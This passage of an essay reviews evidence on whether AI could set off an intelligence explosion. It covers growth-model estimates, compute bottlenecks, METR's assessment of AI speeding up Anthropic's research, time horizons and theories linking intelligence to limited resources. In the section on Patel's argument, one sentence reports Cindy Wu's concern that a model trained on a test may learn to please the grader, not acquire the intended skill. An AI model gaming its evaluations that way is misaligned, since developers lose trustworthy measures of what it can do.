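k/b = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

Transistor density doubled about 20 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times. By this measure k/b was almost 5, well above the threshold of 1. Ideas were getting harder to find, but if chips had been able to do the research themselves, progress would have accelerated.

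AI software seems much closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a k/b of 1.07. It compares this with earlier estimates for several kinds of software.

| Based on | Central estimate of k/b | Range |
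|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate for current AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, and calls for better data. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain has required more resources. This shows diminishing returns, which Moore's law also had, but it doesn't by itself show that they are strong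 enough to slow progress down.

These estimates, which are based on staff numbers, may also overstate how much researchers contributed. AI companies were buying far more chips while they were hiring, and some of the progress may have come from running more experiments.

### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

AI systems that do research need compute to run experiments as well as to think. If a company has a million AI researchers but can test only a hundred ideas a week, most of the researchers may add very little. How much they add depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by improving the choice of what to test.

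Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in the growth model with a combination of research compute, K, and cognitive labor, L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the resulting research effort, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, limited compute caps research effort, and if it is 0, extra labor adds nothing.

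Here is what 150 times as much labor would do with the same amount of compute, if both inputs have equal weight and k is 0.6:

| σ | Research effort | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 52 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58.

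But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, rather than raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive relative to pay. The estimate of σ was now −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, an explosion with fixed compute requires b to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

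Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

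*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula between these extremes, with σ equal to 1, for research and technology in general. It gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7, based on labor's share of spending on research and development. If the same formula and weight applied to AI research, progress would accelerate if 0.7 × k > b. With k = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the left side is 0.42, so progress would barely accelerate, and each doubling would take 0.99 times as long as the last.

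Small experiments offer a way around the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one full-size test. AI might become better than people at choosing and interpreting such tests. Better algorithms also make it cheaper to train and study a model of any given ability. But Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the problem that breakthroughs such as the transformer and mixture of experts help only at large scale, so AI researchers with small experiment budgets might miss the next one.

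Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the gap, but many of the extra tokens may also have gone to work that needs no experiments.

### Research tasks that still need people

The simple growth model also treats a weak researcher as a fraction of a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

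If AI can do a share p of the tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited AI labor can multiply research output by at most

(1 − p)^(−1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation. With that value, output can rise to at most about 6 times its original level if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. If the tasks can't replace one another at all, the limits are 2 times and 10 times. AI research could thus speed up a great deal before AI can do all of it, but a few tasks that AI can't do may limit the speedup.

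An explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, a figure Tadepalli stresses is not a probability. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, which could prevent explosions that the model predicts.

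Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the runs. But Tadepalli's optimism about capability depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length, and each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This may be reasonable for programming, but inventing a new way to learn could be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

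### Could current systems invent what they lack?

We can't tell from the growth model whether faster research leads to AGI, because A measures only efficiency. A 1,024-fold gain in training efficiency would be like having 1,024 times as much training compute. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, that would cut the reducible loss to about 29% of its previous level. If AI research produced nothing but efficiency gains, it would lead to AGI only if scaling does.

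For people who reject the scale claim, the argument therefore works only if AI discovers a different method, not just a cheaper version of the current one. Some of the paradigm shift advocates that Sarma and colleagues describe doubt that current systems are creative enough to do this. An AI that can halve training costs every month might still never find a good way for AI systems to learn on the job.

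Genewein and colleagues describe a similar worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. They consider a current model trained on just as much text, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would have no concept of calculus or universal gravitation. On this view, models are good at recombining existing ideas but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones.

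AI research may not need such a leap, however. Patel argues that it resembles the mathematics AI already excels at, where persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields can achieve a lot. The history of the transformer supports this. Its inventors built a network around attention, a mechanism other researchers had already added to translation models, and dropped the older recurrent design. Researchers have also published many partial solutions to forgetting, and combining several of them might produce a lasting memory.

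Patel's comparison is weaker for checking results. A developer can quickly measure whether a change lowers loss, but it takes much longer to find out whether a model keeps getting better at a job for a year without losing other skills. Testing in simulated jobs would be faster, but a method that succeeds there could fail in a real workplace. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of fast, reliable evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

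The argument may also be circular. Human researchers learn from years of failed experiments, and Patel accepts that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits how productive they are. If good AI research requires those abilities, AI can't take over all the research until someone has supplied them. The argument avoids this circularity if AI can do enough of the work for people to find a way to provide them sooner, or if AI can find a way without having the abilities itself, since a model doesn't need a lasting memory to design one.

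### Kokotajlo and Erdil on an intelligence explosion

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions on November 27, 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, while Erdil put it at 10% to 20%.

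Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, but allows that it could take until 2028 or 2029. Once that happens, Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up, probably by a lot, and weaknesses such as inefficient learning to disappear fairly quickly. The result would be AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience.

Erdil doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough. In the scenario Erdil doubts, AI makes ever better use of a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. Efficiency improves by many orders of magnitude before the process fizzles out, perhaps giving ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but thinks the evidence is too weak to call it likely.

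The published estimates support Erdil's caution because they fall on both sides of the threshold, and nobody has good data on how far extra researchers can replace experiments. Erdil co-wrote the study that produced the chess estimate of 0.83. Kokotajlo's forecast also requires AI to take over the research within about two years and then find what current systems lack. Each step is plausible, but all of them have to happen before 2029.

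Erdil's low estimate is consistent with AGI arriving soon under some definitions. Matching a median adult is a much lower bar than beating every human expert, and a one-time speedup could produce AI that meets the lower bar without an explosion. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation.

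## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Three weeks before Kokotajlo and Erdil's debate, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the best public evidence that the feedback loop in the growth model has started. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and Anthropic withheld most of the data METR found most informative.

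### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

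The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. It chooses the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores under the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above that scores 73%, one 30 points above scores 95%, and one 40 points above scores 98%. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered is therefore a poor guide to how much better the newest one is. METR notes that this is increasingly a problem with Anthropic's benchmarks.

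METR found that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. At the newer rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on the index in one year as it previously made in two. This doesn't mean its models became twice as useful, because an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness in the real world.

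The estimate depends a lot on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

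Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make it hard to argue, as one could from public models alone, that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. A mixture of a jump and a faster pace is still possible. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that it fits well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. METR judges overall that the pace has about doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3.

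### What caused the acceleration

METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier, slower trend already reflects steady growth. Compute could explain the steeper trend only if its growth had sped up, and METR had internal figures to check whether it had.

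Training compute is not the only kind that matters, however. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

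If AI tripled the effective amount of research labor while research compute stayed the same, software progress would be 1.8 times as fast. If the company also tripled its research compute, progress would be three times as fast, and labor would account for only 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once the contribution of compute is counted.

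AI may still be the underlying cause, because the extra experiments are worth paying for only if AI supplies ideas to test. But whether the speedup comes from AI or from added compute affects how long it can continue, since a company can't keep tripling its research compute without buying chips or taking them from something else. The assessment doesn't settle the question because METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute.

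METR says that factors unrelated to AI probably also influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers it quotes mentioned hiring, and a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor". nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, which had a similar speedup in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, nostalgebraist points out, because agents were not good enough then.

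Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly because they can't see the evidence for METR's judgment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and its details on bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take its judgment seriously.

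METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### What the companies report

According to Patel, Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a measure of how much of the work AI performs. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code while engineers directed and reviewed it, so "leading" presumably means directing work as well as carrying it out.

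The share of work that AI does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any staff time, the staff could get through about 1.35 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to help a great deal with the work that people still lead.

The amount of code is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. The gain depends on how an engineer's useful output grows with the amount of code. If it grew with the cube root, for example, eight times the code would double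 the output.

Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. OpenAI evidently considers the agents worth paying for, but the increase doesn't show how much faster its research went.

In informal reports that Cotra cites, Anthropic's employees estimate that AI speeds them up by a factor of about 12. But in May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and warned that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

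### Developers who were slower with AI

METR's best evidence for that warning comes from its own trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced developers working on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

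METR started a larger follow-up later in 2025. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. The experiment had also become difficult to run because many developers declined to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are probably the tasks where it helps most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much.

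The first trial tested models that are now almost two years old, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's assessment. It is still a good reason to discount the 12-fold figure. If developers can believe they are faster when they are actually slower, their estimates of a large speedup could also be far off.

### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons avoid the problem of self-reports by testing the models directly. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

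P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The model may take much less time than the person, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The figures reported for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, fit a curve with a β of about 0.6. On that curve, Astra would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. METR (2026) explains that errors in estimated task lengths tend to push 80% horizons down and, for the most capable models, 50% horizons up. But a long 50% horizon clearly isn't enough for work that has to be reliable.

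Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. If this continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028.

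The trend is clearer than any single measurement. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the January software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra also noted that the margin of error for the model's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure, based on a different set of tasks, is close to the January forecast.

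The larger doubt is whether horizons on test tasks carry over to real work. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with new figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

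Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since the 80% horizon reported for Astra was 70 minutes, not 26.7 hours. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% even on the shortest tasks. Still, 12 minutes is very short, and it comes from the kind of work that AI would have to take over for the speed argument to hold.

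### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

Until recently, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. By Patel's account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

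Patel thinks AI research will go the same way, because it too rewards persistence and connections between neighboring fields. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel how people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The field also has good measures, such as the loss on held-out text, so an AI researcher can check whether a change helped. Better learning methods also tend to be useful far beyond the problem that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first got reasoning models to work on high school math and simple programs. AI that is only good at machine learning research could therefore produce AI that is good at almost everything.

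Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them, and building the data and training environments to do so. A developer who wants a model with good judgment has to decide what would count as evidence of it, and a model trained on the resulting test may learn to please the grader instead.

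Patel replies that AI research already has measures of general progress. Besides loss, Patel suggests checking how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. On data, Patel cites the study with Han as evidence that public pretraining data has improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field.

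Patel is persuasive about learning methods, since the transformer and reasoning models did turn out to be general. The proposed measures are less convincing, because models have done extremely well on two of them without becoming general, as Wu would expect. Astra already learns small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, and AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, yet Patel still says GPT-6 can't work as a video editor. Loss is a better measure, but Kaplan found that it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds.

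The test with old texts is harder to game. But if every current method fails it completely, researchers can't tell which one came closest to passing. None of Patel's measures covers lasting learning on the job, which takes a long time to test.

### Work that is hard to score

AI researchers need good judgment about which ideas to pursue when they can't rely on a score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

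*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests research judgment more directly, by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, especially as it was the highest of several scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models, of which two scored near chance and one below it. The sample is too small to show that models got worse, but the results show no sign of the rapid progress models made in mathematics over the same months.

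This weakens Patel's argument only to the extent that AI research depends on such judgment. When experiments need little compute, a company can test both proposals and keep the one that works. For large training runs it has to choose beforehand, and a model that picks the better idea 60% of the time isn't much help. Models may also be better at judging other kinds of AI research than the safety proposals in *TASTE*, because safety results are often harder to measure than a drop in loss.

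### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from methods. Doubling the total pace then requires methods to improve

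1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI, Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3.

Progress in methods depends on labor and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute is fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because ideas get harder to find. That is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees report, but given METR's trial, their reports don't strongly confirm the estimate.

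Tadepalli's objection would lower the figure a lot. If Anthropic increased its research compute and research labor by the same factor, that factor would need to be only 2 to 3, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra's larger claim is that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic moved at double its old pace, so it made as much progress as it previously would have in two years. In a simple model, that much progress is always enough to double the pace again. The same amount of progress then takes six months, then three months, and the pace becomes infinite after one more year. Real progress would run into some limit first. The table shows how the result changes if each doubling of the pace needs more progress than the one before.

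| Progress needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time until the next doubling | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | The pace becomes infinite after 1 year in total |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | The pace becomes infinite after 3 years in total |
| Twice as much | 1 year | The pace doubles every year |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

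Nobody knows which row is right, because there has been only one doubling. If it came largely from scaling up reinforcement learning or from hiring, it may not repeat. A shortage of compute for experiments would also make the extrapolation wrong. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The index also measures well-specified tasks, so models could make enormous gains on it while still choosing badly between research proposals.

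More data from Anthropic would help to settle the question of compounding fairly soon. Under the first row's assumptions, AECI should rise by about 29 points between October 2026 and April 2027, compared with about 15 if the current pace holds.

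## Whether intelligence comes from working under limits

Defenders of scale and speed expect AGI to come from more chips, text or researchers. Others claim that limited resources can make a learner more general. A system with plenty of memory can store every example it meets, and one with plenty of time can try every answer, but a system short of both has to find rules that cover many cases.

### An ideal agent with unlimited compute

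Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, asked what the best possible agent would do if calculation cost nothing. The answer, an agent called AIXI, has a definition that fits on one line:

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

- a_k is the action the agent takes now, at step k.
- r_k to r_m are the rewards from now until the last step that counts, m.
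- The alternating "max" and Σ signs run through every possible future action and everything the agent might observe after it.
- q is any program that would produce the agent's whole history so far, followed by the future under consideration.
- ℓ(q) is the length of that program in bits, so shorter programs get more weight.

AIXI considers every possible explanation of its experience, drops those that a new observation contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gives the explanations the same kind of weights that Legg and Hutter use in their measure of intelligence, and it gets the highest possible score on that measure.

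Nobody can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm, although a program could in principle approximate its choices ever more closely. Hutter also described a computable version that does at least as well as any other agent whose program has at most l bits and uses at most t units of time, but its own computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text) and t is one second, that is about 4 × 10²² years.

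AIXI has no built-in knowledge of language, physics or people, but with unlimited compute, brute force would be enough to give it general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. The practical problem of building AGI is therefore entirely one of working within limits. Tighter limits wouldn't necessarily help, just as stronger gravity wouldn't improve bridges, even though gravity makes them hard to design.

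### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

The computer scientist Pei Wang makes limits part of the definition. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has to meet three conditions:

- It is finite, so it has to manage its speed and memory.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
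- It is open, meaning that nobody restricts in advance what it may be told or asked to do.

By this definition AIXI isn't intelligent, since its resources are always sufficient. Wang points out that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, even if the answer is perfect.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that adaptation in Wang's sense is more about effort than outcome. A system could make the best use of what it has, fail at most tasks, and still count as intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which is closer to how we judge animals and human experts.

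Wang's definition does not rule out large models. It treats resources as insufficient relative to the problem, and even a model a thousand times larger than GPT-6 would face problems that it couldn't solve by brute force. Current models do badly under the definition because their parameters stay fixed while the world changes, not because of their size.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, applies the idea of scarcity to people. A human life contains less than a million hours of experience, so people have to learn quickly. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived. People also break problems into parts because each person has only one brain with a fixed capacity. Because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another, they rely on language and teaching.

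Griffiths's best example is the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Those methods also carry over to other puzzles. People commonly solve the 4×4×4 cube by first reducing it to an ordinary cube, whereas the ordinary cube's lookup table has no entries for the 4×4×4.

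Cognitive scientists call this approach resource rationality. A resource-rational agent chooses the strategy with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − cost of the computation

Suppose a delivery driver can work out a 62-minute route in one minute, or the perfect 60-minute route in ten. The quick method is better, because it takes 63 minutes in total instead of 70. If a computer can find the perfect route in a second, that route becomes the better choice, and using the computer doesn't make the driver less intelligent.

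Griffiths similarly concludes that AI systems without human limits may lack the traits that people associate with intelligence, but could still have "a different flavor of intelligence". The argument explains why human minds are the way they are, but doesn't show that a general intelligence has to work like that.

### How a short rule beats a table

Compression gives the most precise link between scarcity and generality. The minimum description length principle is to choose the explanation of the data that takes the fewest bits in total. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) uses the standard form:

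L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the model (the rule), and L(D | M) is the length of what the rule leaves unexplained in the data.

Suppose a learner sees 500 of the numbers from 0 to 999, each labeled "yes" or "no". A table of the labels takes 500 bits, one per label. The rule "yes if the digits add up to an even number" might take 60 bits in some programming language. If the rule gets five labels wrong, listing those exceptions takes about 9 bits each, for a total of 105 bits. The rule also gives an answer for each of the other 500 numbers, which the table doesn't cover.

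A learner with room for only 200 bits couldn't store the whole table, but it wouldn't necessarily find the rule. It might store 200 of the labels and guess the rest. A learner with unlimited memory can still prefer the shorter description. Generality here comes from the preference for short rules, and cutting memory is a crude way to produce that preference.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The 500 examples don't prove that the rule is right, because someone could have labeled the unseen numbers by tossing a coin. In 1996, David Wolpert proved that if every possible labeling is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, a result now called a no-free-lunch theorem.

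For example, there are four ways to label two unseen numbers: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. On average, it gets one of the two right, the same as by guessing, however many examples it has already seen.

A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, which Griffiths defines as whatever influences its conclusion other than the data. The less data there is, the more the bias matters. A table of all 1,000 labels would be perfect, but with only ten labels, the learner's conclusion depends almost entirely on which rules it tries first.

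The real world doesn't produce all labelings equally often, so the theorem doesn't prove that general intelligence is impossible or that developers have to build in human knowledge, though people sometimes read it that way. AIXI's only bias is toward short programs, and that may be enough for any world with regularities in it. Neural networks get their biases from their design and training.

It is less clear that simplicity is the right bias. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) compares three strategies: maximizing resources, simplicity, or the weakness of constraints. A weak constraint rules out as little as possible while still meeting the requirements. For example, a robot that only has to keep its arm off a hot stove has more ways to cope when someone moves a pan than one that has to follow an exact path.

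In experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest constraints improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest. Binary arithmetic is a very small test, but Bennett also argues more generally that simplicity isn't a property of a rule's behavior, because the rule's length depends on the language used to write it. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of reference computer.

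Bennett accepts that scale will work eventually, but says that this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually". Bennett expects AGI to combine all three strategies, and says that large models such as GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that this claim is too strong, though Bennett already considered the earlier reasoning model o3 a hybrid and not a product of scale alone. A developer could build a preference for simplicity or weakness into a system that fills a data center, so neither preference depends on limited resources.

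### What a limit on time does

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, make the strongest mathematical case for a limit, and the limit is on time. They consider tasks where a program can check the answer, such as proving a theorem. A system that tries every possibility will find the answer sooner or later, so learning can't make it more accurate. Learning can only make it faster, by

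speed-up = 2^I

where I is the number of bits of information that the training data provides about the solution. Each useful bit halves the search, and ten bits make it 1,024 times as fast.

Suppose a system with no training would need 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, to find a certain proof. How much it has to learn depends on how long it is allowed to search.

| Steps allowed | Bits the system has to learn |
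|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 10 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 0 |

In the last row the system gets a perfect score without having learned anything. Achille and Soatto call such a system a savant. Similarly, a chess program with unlimited time could search every line of play to the end and never learn what a good position looks like. Achille and Soatto therefore recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute, and penalizing a model for the time it takes during training.

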